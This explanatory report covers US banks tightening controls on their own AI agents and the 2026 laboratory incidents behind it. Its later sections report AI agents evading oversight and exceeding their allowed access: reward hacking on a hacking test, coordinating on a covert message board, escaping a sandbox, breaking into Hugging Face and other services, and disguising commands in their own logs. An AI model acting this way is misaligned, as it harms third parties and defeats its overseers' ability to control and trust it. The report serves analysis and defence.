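# How US banks tightened controls on their own AI agents after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

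## AI agents inside banks and the terms needed to discuss them

Several large and mid-sized US banks are tightening controls on the AI agents they built themselves, Reuters reported on November 23 in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). The banks were reacting to events in July, when experimental agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Banks were already blocking other companies' agents from their customers' accounts.

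An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using other software. A language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text in response. It can open a customer's file or move money only if a bank connects it to software that does those things.

### How an agent works

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a bakery has applied for a loan, and a loan officer types a request to check that the application is complete, work out whether the business can afford the payments, and leave a note in the file.

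A chatbot could explain what a complete application contains and check any documents the officer pasted into the chat, but the officer would still have to fetch and file them. Conventional bank software could fetch and file them too, but only by following steps a programmer set in advance, such as opening the form, checking a certain field, and sending a standard letter if the field is empty. It does the same thing every time, and it stops or fails in cases the programmer did not foresee.

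An agent has two parts, the language model and an ordinary program wrapped around it. The wrapper sends the model the officer's request, the bank's standing instructions and a list of tools, which are pieces of software the model may request. The model responds in text. If that text is a request for a tool, the wrapper runs the tool and sends the output back to the model, which responds again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the wrapper stops the loop.

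For the bakery, the model first outputs a request for the application folder, and the wrapper fetches it from the records system. The folder holds the form, a credit report and one tax return, but the bank requires two returns. The model then outputs a request to use a calculator, which divides the $150,000 a year the bakery has available for debt payments by the $120,000 a year it would owe, giving a ratio of 1.25. Finally, the model writes a note that the loan looks affordable on the figures supplied and that a tax return is missing, and the wrapper saves the note in the file.

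No programmer wrote a rule for the missing tax return. The model reported the gap here, but it might instead have asked to search the archive for an older loan to the same owner, or written to the bakery if its tools included one for sending email. A helpful clerk might do any of these things, but the bank might want the agent only to report the gap. Testing can show what an agent usually does, but it can't give the bank a written set of steps to read and approve, as conventional software does. The bank can still list exactly which tools the agent has and what each can reach, which largely explains why so many of the controls in the Reuters report concern access.

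Real agents follow much the same loop. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a case study from May 2026, describes one at BNY, the New York bank formerly called Bank of New York Mellon. A fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time to ask why a transfer has not settled. The agent reads the message, gauges its urgency, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply, which waits in a queue until a human manager reviews it. Microsoft says inquiries that once waited days now get an answer the same day. The case study also promotes Microsoft's AI software, but it describes the agent's steps clearly.

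### Credentials, permissions and the place where an agent runs

The bakery's folder is in a restricted system, so the wrapper has to present a credential, which is a password, key or token used to prove who is asking and gain access. A credential works for whoever holds it, so the records system responds the same way to a careful clerk, an agent doing its job and an agent acting outside its assigned task.

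Banks control access to their systems through identity and access management, which records who or what may use each system and is used to grant and withdraw that access. When a clerk joins the lending team, an administrator adds permissions, and when the clerk leaves, the administrator removes them. An agent can have its own entry in the access management system, or it can use the login of the employee who started it. Using the employee's login is quicker to set up, but the agent can then reach everything the employee can, and the logs record the agent's actions under the employee's name.

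Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Under that rule, the loan agent could read the bakery's folder, run the calculator and add a note, and its access would end once it had filed the note. It could not search the archive for the missing tax return, even if the officer would have welcomed the help. Least privilege can block useful work by any person or program, but this is a bigger drawback for an agent than for older software, because a bank buys an agent partly to handle situations nobody planned for.

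Where the agent runs also matters. A production system does the bank's daily work, with real customers and money. A test environment is a set of computers kept separate for trying out software, and a sandbox is a test environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Before the loan agent handles a real bakery's application, the bank would run it in a test environment on made-up applications, where a wrongly sent email reaches nobody. If someone leaves a working production credential on a test machine, or an open route to the internet, the agent can still reach systems outside the test environment.

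### What banks use agents for

*Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) uses Reuters reporting from July to describe the work large banks were giving to agents. Much of it is in wealth management, which means advising well-off clients on their money. At UBS, a Swiss bank with a large American wealth business, agents review meeting notes, accounts and emails and send advisors thousands of alerts a day, such as a notice that a client's annuity is about to mature. Once an advisor approves a trade or money transfer, the agents can also carry it out. Morgan Stanley's agents help advisors with routine tasks, and in July the bank planned to begin testing assistants that talk to clients at any hour. Its head of AI for wealth management promised that humans would keep oversight at all times and that agents would have no autonomy over portfolio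 decisions.

These agents differ greatly in how much harm a mistake would do. A bad alert wastes a minute of an advisor's time, while a bad transfer moves a client's money. The only safeguard against a bad transfer is approval by an advisor, who may have already approved forty others that morning.

Client checks are another common use of agents. Banks have to establish who their customers are before doing business with them, which is slow and involves many documents. Almazora reported that Goldman Sachs was working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to automate client vetting and onboarding, as well as trade accounting. JPMorgan saw similar promise in corporate treasury, the management of companies' cash. It had also published a research note on eight agents that sort market conditions into four types and shift investments accordingly. Those agents were tested on about twenty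 years of past data, so the note is weak evidence of what JPMorgan lets agents do with real money.

BNY adopted AI agents early and widely. In 2025, Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails* described dozens of agents with their own company logins and human managers. One type cleaned up code and the other validated payment instructions. BNY assigned each copy of an agent to a narrowly defined team to limit its access to information. This applied the principle of least privilege more than a year before the November report. The bank had more than 100 of these "digital employees" by October 2025, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), and 134 by its January earnings call, according to NASCUS's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (2026), an excerpt from a CNBC article.

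The agents have real logins, though describing them as staff is partly marketing, as is the nickname of one agent, Payment Pete. Almazora quoted BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, as saying of the digital employee that "it can actually operate in the systems". BNY reports large results. According to Microsoft, open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%, and checks that used to take five or six minutes now finish in under 30 seconds. A bank with such results is unlikely to switch its agents off in response to a security scare.

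### How many banks use them

*AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Banking* (2026), a slide deck from the audit and advisory firm KPMG, reports that 51% of banks were piloting AI agents in mid-2026, which is the most widely cited figure. Another 39% had moved past pilots and were either scaling agents across several functions or running multiple agents together, and the remaining 10% were exploring the idea. These shares add up to 100%, so none of the reported categories covers banks that had considered agents and decided against them.

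The slides' note about 204 business leaders describes KPMG's survey across all industries. The accompanying press release, KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), gives the banking sample as 100 senior leaders at organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, surveyed between May 4 and June 2. So "51% of banks" means about 51 executives. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. The survey also included no small banks, and KPMG advises banks on dividing work between agents and people, so it has some commercial interest in banks appearing active in this area.

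The larger difficulty is that there is no agreed definition of agent deployment. In June, KPMG put deployment across all industries at 53%, which would leave banks, at 39%, well behind other large companies. In September, KPMG reported that the all-industry figure had risen to 62%, but described it in one place as the share deploying agents and in another as the share "building, testing, or deploying" them. If the second description is correct, the comparable figure for banks includes pilots and is 90%, which would put banks far ahead. It is unclear from the data which description is correct.

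Counts of agents are also a poor measure of how much a bank has automated. UBS employees were using more than 12,700 personal agents by the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *UBS Employees Run 12,700 AI Agents as Bank Automation Accelerates* (2026). That is almost a hundred times BNY's January figure, but it does not necessarily mean that UBS had automated a hundred times as much. The word "agent" covers both an assistant that one employee sets up for personal use and a payments agent with its own login and manager. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advised treating claims of adoption skeptically for this reason, and because banks lack a way to gauge the return on their spending.

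Most large US banks were probably at least trying agents by mid-2026, and a substantial minority had probably put them to regular work. In KPMG's survey, only 59% of the banking leaders agreed that their organization had the capabilities and governance to manage the risks of AI as it scaled, and 41% named a shortage of human oversight skills among the biggest obstacles to deploying agents. KPMG finished collecting those answers about a month before the July incident began to cause concern.

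### Who supplies the model and who grants the access

Banks usually buy access to the language model at the center of an agent from an AI company rather than build their own. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026) reported in November that, according to Anthropic, the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use Claude. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude. Many banks buy from several suppliers. BNY's internal platform combines models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking*.

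The AI company trains the model, so it largely determines how the model tends to behave, including how it interprets an ambiguous instruction and whether it gives up or tries another route when a tool fails. The bank decides nearly everything else. It writes the agent's standing instructions, chooses its tools, issues its credentials and decides which steps need a person's approval. This division has been a little less clear since May, when Anthropic began offering ready-made agents for credit memos, client checks and statement auditing, but the bank still controls what those agents can access.

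Under this division, a bank can withdraw an agent's login in minutes, but it cannot retrain the model and has only limited means of finding out why the model acted as it did. The agents that reached Hugging Face were experimental models in OpenAI's own tests, not products in use at a bank. But banks buy models from OpenAI, and the incident raised doubts about the part of the arrangement they do not control. A bank's natural response is to tighten the controls it does have, such as those on logins.

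An in-house agent is one that a bank builds or configures and runs inside its own systems, usually with a model bought from an AI company. The loan agent and Payment Pete are both in-house, regardless of who trained their models. An outside agent, which Reuters and many banks call a third-party agent, acts in a customer's bank account but is run by the customer or another company. One example is a budgeting app's agent that logs in as the customer and pays the bills. The bank doesn't control an outside agent's instructions or tools, and can only decide whether to give it access.

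Three federal agencies supervise how banks use AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks. The Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that belong to its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and oversees most other state-chartered banks.

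## What Reuters reported and how well it is sourced

Reuters relied on unnamed "banking and industry sources". Four of them described the general tightening, and one or two described each of the more specific measures. The last three rows of the table come from *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), a retelling of the Reuters story in the Pakistani newspaper The News International. The retelling does not give the number of sources for those rows.

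| Measure | Unnamed sources | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what in-house agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four | Under way |
| Getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity | Four | Under way |
| Separating agents more firmly from other technology | Two | Under way |
| Bringing agents into existing identity and access management | Two | Under way |
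| Restricting agents' credentials and the activities and systems open to them | Two | Under way |
| Keeping test environments isolated from production systems | Two | Under way |
| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | One | Under way |
| Keeping passwords and records out of agents' reach | One | Under way |
| Preparing backup plans in case a bank has to shut an agent down | One | Being tested |
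| Detecting an agent that is using an employee's credentials | Not given | Being studied |
| Checking kill switches, which cut a running agent off from other systems at once | Not given | Under review |
| Capping how much work an agent can do | Not given | Under way |

These counts should not be added together. Reuters attributed most of the specific measures to "two of the sources" or "one of the sources", which suggests that the same four people account for nearly all of the table. A low count does not imply disagreement, since the other sources may not have discussed that measure.

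The measures with the most sources are also the least specific. All four people said banks were limiting agents' access, but any bank that follows the principle of least privilege already does that, and removing a single permission would fit the description. A limit on how long an agent can work is more specific and would change how a bank runs its agents. But only one person described it, and it's unclear how many banks that person knows about.

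The only person named in the retelling is Naresh Raheja, an independent AI risk specialist who used to work at the OCC. He said banks were putting much more emphasis on monitoring agents after deployment, because agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal. This supports the general picture of banks tightening controls, but Raheja does not speak for a bank, and the reason he gave does not depend on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

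### What the report leaves out

Reuters didn't name the banks or say how many there were beyond "several". It also didn't date the individual measures, so readers can't tell whether a bank cut its agents' permissions the week after the incident or in November. The report didn't say how long any time limit was or how many agents were affected.

Some secrecy is to be expected, since banks have good reason not to publish the details of their security, and employees who discuss it without permission could lose their jobs. But the story is hard to check because no particular bank has had to confirm or deny it. Journalists who reported in October on limits for outside agents could name the banks. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, listed JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had already named four of the five.

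The News International reported that incidents of this kind had not yet affected any bank, so the measures are precautions. The newspaper edited its retelling carelessly. For instance, the opening mentions only mid-sized banks, while Reuters reported large ones too. Measures that appear only in the retelling therefore deserve somewhat less weight.

### Which controls were new

The News International reported that some of the access controls already existed and that banks have since tested, reinforced or extended them. It did not specify which controls were old and which were new, except to say that banks were reinforcing existing safeguards against agents altering the evidence of their own actions. Identity and access management is older than these controls, but banks are now bringing more of their agents into it.

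Public statements from before July give some idea of where banks started. BNY was already limiting its agents' access to information in 2025. By April 2026, JPMorganChase's *Securing agentic AI* was arguing that banks need controls both when they build an agent and while it is acting. It also called for complete records of what an agent does, in a form that would reveal any tampering. This recommendation is close to the measure on passwords and records that a single source described to Reuters in November.

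A bank's article about good practice does not prove that the bank follows it. In a comment to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, JPMorgan Chase itself wrote that many practices for governing agents "remain nascent" and that companies had not adopted them uniformly. It added that a bank using another company's agent may depend on that company for the information needed to oversee the agent.

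Kill switches were probably new to many banks. In June, American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covered a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks. The 72% figure is for AI models in general, and a bank without a kill switch for its loan-scoring model may still be able to disconnect an agent by withdrawing its login. Even so, an autumn review of kill switches would have been more than a routine check at most banks in the study.

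This suggests that the tightening differed from bank to bank. At a bank like BNY or JPMorgan, much of it was probably testing and extending existing controls. A mid-sized bank that had let agents run on employees' logins would have had to build more new controls.

### The internal review teams

According to The News International, several large and mid-sized banks set up internal teams after the July incident to study how the models had bypassed their restrictions, assess whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses, and recommend further protections.

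For the first task, a bank has to rely largely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose, since the incident happened on their computers. A bank can do the second itself. For example, if OpenAI's agents got out through an open network route, the bank can search its own test machines for one. The third produces only advice, which the bank does not have to follow. Reuters did not report how many people were on the teams or what they found, so it is unclear which measures in the table came from their recommendations.

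According to The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had already assembled similar teams in the spring to fix software flaws found by Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding them. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in May that he thought the bank had "hundreds of people doing it full time".

The Mythos teams were fixing vulnerabilities that an outside attacker could use, while the later teams were examining what the bank's own agent might do with access it already had. Both tasks need people who understand AI and the bank's security, and there are few of them, so some banks may have given the new task to an existing team.

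### Whether the July incident caused the tightening

Reuters stated as fact that the scrutiny of in-house agents was a reaction to OpenAI's models escaping their safeguards, but did not say how many sources supported this. It attributed to the four sources a closely related claim, that banks were limiting access in order to avoid incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It also wrote that banks "had already been" blocking outside agents while cracking down on their own, which could mean that some of the work on in-house agents began before July.

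The timing fits the claim. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible for the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The week before, Hugging Face had blamed an autonomous system of AI agents without knowing which model powered it. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, the trade newspaper American Banker was drawing lessons for banks. Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, noted that the intrusion had not directly affected the financial industry but called it a warning to banks deploying agents. Cao (2026), in *OpenAI's security incident offers 3 lessons for banks*, thought it gave executives reason to rethink some technology choices.

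Bankers were also thinking about incidents at Anthropic. In August, *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reported that Anthropic's agents had left their sandboxes three times and attacked other companies' systems. Many banks buy models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the second disclosure made it harder to treat the July breach as one supplier's mistake.

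Warnings to banks are weaker evidence than steps the banks took themselves. *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms* (Crosman, 2026), published in September, comes closer to showing such steps. It describes an industry already preparing its defenses two months before the Reuters report. However, it is about banks defending themselves against swarms, which are large groups of agents working together, and that is a different problem from restraining a bank's own loan agent. Separating critical systems would help with both.

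Capital One took the clearest public step of any named bank when it became a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance about a week after OpenAI's announcement. The alliance, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, builds open-source tools for finding and fixing security flaws in AI. PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI’s Own Hack* connects the alliance to the breach and describes Capital One as one of the only founding members, among more than 35, whose main business is banking. Joining shows concern about AI security but reveals little about what Capital One's own agents are allowed to do. None of these public statements and actions links a restriction on a bank's in-house agents to the July incident, so that link still depends on Reuters' unnamed sources.

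Pressure from supervisors is the most serious rival explanation for the controls. The Daily Record (2026) reported on June 12, more than a month before OpenAI's announcement, that supervisors were asking banks how they kept AI systems from exceeding their authorized access. Supervisors wanted to see limits on model behavior and data access, and asked about human oversight and kill switches. This account also relies on unnamed sources, but it described several of the controls in the November report before the incident that supposedly prompted them. In October, *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that US and European regulators were still scrutinizing banks' agents, as well as the banks' ability to recover from serious disruptions, which is what the backup plans are for.

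Mythos had also made AI a security concern for bank executives months earlier. In April, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. The Star's *Wall Street watchdogs pause some cyber exams after Mythos shock* (2026) reports that by May, regulators had paused some cybersecurity examinations to give banks time to fix the weaknesses Mythos exposed. The concern about Mythos probably explains some of the general spending on security. It explains limits on in-house agents less well, because a bank can have software flaws without running any agents.

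The claim that the incident prompted these measures is strongest for the internal teams, whose first task was to study the incident. It is also plausible for the isolation of test environments, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from one. It is weaker for access limits and kill switches, since supervisors were already asking about both. Banks also had another reason to cap an agent's work, because doing so reduces cost. The incident most likely sped up work that many banks had already begun or knew they would have to do, and gave security staff a vivid example to use when asking for money.

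### The claimed chilling effect

One source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest AI models. This claim goes further than the others because it implies that banks held back from using new technology as well as adding controls to it. But the source then described the result as tighter limits on credentials, activities and systems, so banks may have given new models less access rather than declining to use them.

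Reports from the following weeks do not show banks generally retreating from AI. On August 20, *Back to AI future* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026), a newsletter from Evident, which tracks AI in banking, reported that banks were using cutting-edge AI to improve their older AI systems. A week later, *What good’s your intern* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) reported that Western lenders had found an indirect way to use Chinese models. A bank that had lost confidence in OpenAI might change suppliers in this way without slowing its use of AI.

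This is weak evidence against the claim. Banks plan such projects months ahead, so work reported in August may reflect decisions made in the spring, and banks publicize launches much more readily than postponements. Counts of agents, such as the 12,700 at UBS, are not conclusive either, because a bank can add thousands of agents that run on last year's model while its security team holds back the newest one.

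If banks did adopt new models more slowly after July, the incident is only one possible reason. Goldman Sachs cut off its Hong Kong employees from Claude in April, and JPMorgan had done the same by June because of licensing and terms of service, according to American Banker's *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*. Also in June, three days after Anthropic launched its two newest models, the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to them, according to American Banker's *'Stop prompting, start delegating'*. The order was short-lived, but a bank with staff in many countries would have had reason to hesitate before building on a model that could become unavailable again.

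Old banks also have the ordinary difficulties of adopting new technology. In Evident's *Model dating game*, a Bank of America executive reportedly compared the bank's staff to local car mechanics who had been sold a Formula 1 car. Commerzbank's chief executive said that employees' use of AI tools varied widely. Separating these causes would require comparing how long banks took to deploy new models before and after July. The source may well have seen projects stall, but one person's account cannot show how common that was.

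## The laboratory incidents of 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. In July it was running ExploitGym, in which each agent is given a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they got out through a shared service inside OpenAI that supplied ordinary software packages and that all of them could reach.

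### The warnings before the attack

The trouble started two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new research models. OpenAI's technical report traces it to tasks that the agents had no legitimate way to complete. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet that it could not open. It tried to get online through the package service and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through the service, partly by using tips from the board.

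Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access, but this did not lead to a wider response. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the package service, and the next day a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognized that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

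On July 4, the agents' traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then blocked the flaws it had found and switched to a rebuilt copy of the service, which incidentally erased the message board. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account of the same investigation, that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI's own responders had identified it eight days before, but the information did not reach the people deciding whether to restart. They fixed a software flaw and then resumed a test that still contained apparently impossible tasks, on a service that the agents still shared.

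### The intrusion and its discovery

On July 8, agents used another previously unknown flaw in the package service to get back onto the internet and set up a new message board. The next day they broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and began using it as a base. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them for the other agents.

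On July 11, agents used exposed credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's software to begin running their own commands on its production servers. According to OpenAI, they went from controlling one small part of one system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The intrusion continued until July 13.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

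OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the package service, and staff began stopping the test. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

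In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the July 19 alert, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and announced it. A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems also triggered the alert. If the agents had stopped after attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI might well have learned of its part from that company's investigators, who had already found the address of OpenAI's package service in their records.

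The July 21 statement attributed the incident to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never planned to release. It had stopped all training and use of that model on July 25. The full report followed on August 26. It was 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and an independent review published the same day was 91.

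### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging system. They also copied private data related to the hacking tests, including a file from a user's account, and put some of what they took into public datasets. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the software, but the change never reached production.

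Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. This mattered because a corrupted model could have spread the damage to many other companies. At the time of its disclosure, the company was still checking whether the agents had reached partner or customer data.

The agents also got into accounts at other companies. OpenAI linked four accounts, each on a different service, to the Hugging Face attack. The agents got into all four with exposed credentials. They used one to relay traffic and stage files and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. OpenAI found a few more such accounts in other tests. It reported no evidence of wider harm to the services, and Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its platform.

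OpenAI's own research systems fared worse than these services. Between July 13 and July 19, agents gained administrator control of a group of research servers and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and picked up material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or the operation of its products.

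### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and the scoring is never a perfect measure of what the developers want. In OpenAI's best-known example, from about ten years ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly for points, and never finished the race. Most reward hacks in current models are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website.

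ExploitGym gave agents strong reasons to look for a shortcut. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. Agents with an apparently impossible task kept searching until they found other agents doing the same, whereas most agents with a solvable task had little need of help.

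The research model was also unusually persistent, because OpenAI had trained it to keep trying and to work with other agents. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that reward hacking had become more frequent as it progressed. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got around the restriction, copied the original and received a high score, so the training reinforced the behavior. These findings make the July attack much less surprising, but they do not prove that training caused it.

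Most of the agents had already worked out their flags by cheating before the attack on Hugging Face began. They kept going because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents' messages to one another also weakened their restraint. One agent wrote in its reasoning (the text a model produces as it works through a problem) that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent, which had no reliable way to decide whose instructions to follow, treated this as permission and went ahead.

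OpenAI had placed fewer restrictions on the agents than its customers' agents would have. It had turned off some safeguards for the test, and later found that these can make such behavior more than a hundred times rarer. It was also not monitoring the agents' reasoning. OpenAI has since addressed that gap and added a rule that staff should pause a run if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

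### The METR and Redwood Research review

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote, and a copy of the main message board.

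About 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. During its busiest period, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%, so the problem was not confined to an experimental model that no customer could buy.

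The agents divided up the work, and some took charge. While it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, to collect information for the rest. Nobody had asked them to work this way. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training in teamwork might explain the behavior, but the reviewers did not investigate how it arose.

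Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents behind the attack mostly wanted information about the scorer, so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's first statement had described them as going after test solutions. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, about 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model sorted the motives, and the reviewers did not have time to check its work in detail. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and the two motives often overlapped.

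The review also suggests that the test contained more impossible tasks than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be broken into using the intended flaw. If the estimate is right, models had probably been passing some of these tasks by unintended routes well before July.

Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One agent concluded in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The reviewers found only three to six agents that considered reporting the activity to a person, and none reported it.

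Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records, an agent disguised a command or its output as something else. All the cases the reviewers found were small tests that were easy to spot. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer, and the reviewers saw only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. However, a successful deception would be hard to find in records that agents had tried to alter.

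How the attack ended is also somewhat uncertain. Early on July 12, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The reviewers think some outside process probably shut them down. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, so the speed of its defenses was only part of what limited the damage.

The review has serious limits. The reviewers had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of it, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the dates under review and could remove confidential information. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. The review is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but the explanation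 of how training contributed depends on OpenAI alone.

### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported that its models had reached the internet and gained access to real organizations' systems in three incidents. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Willison (2026), citing Anthropic's account, noted that the incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organization.

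"Breakouts" is a misleading term for these incidents, though bankers heard them described that way. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the tests for it, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic said it had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. When Claude came across the three organizations, it treated them as simulated targets and got into their systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude never deliberately tried to escape.

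On this account, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and recognized that they were attacking a real company, while Anthropic's models followed their instructions in an environment that people had misconfigured. However, the account of what Claude took to be real comes from Anthropic itself, which has since agreed to let METR investigate. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and covers records from outside the period of the incidents, giving METR considerably more access than it had at OpenAI.

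Anthropic was also slow to notice. McCann's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* (2026) reported that the first three known incidents dated from April, and that the company suspended its hacking tests on July 23 and began notifying the organizations on July 27. Two of the three organizations were reportedly unaware of the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* later reported a fourth incident, which occurred in January but was not discovered until August. Six runs out of 141,006 is a very low rate, but it is not very reassuring because neither Anthropic nor most of the victims noticed for months.

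On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The model misused access it was supposed to have, so this was not an escape either.

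All of these Anthropic cases happened in testing, with safeguards against hacking turned off.

### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's monitoring

METR, an outside research group, documented 44 cases of agents from major developers misbehaving, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The cases range from breaking out of test environments to faking results, so the total is a poor measure of how often agents do something as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

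One case that worried governments took place in Australia. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI was also training and testing the models behind the Hugging Face attack in June, so the breach could plausibly have come from a training or test run. The timing does not prove this, but firmer evidence would be needed to count the case as an example of an agent going wrong in ordinary use.

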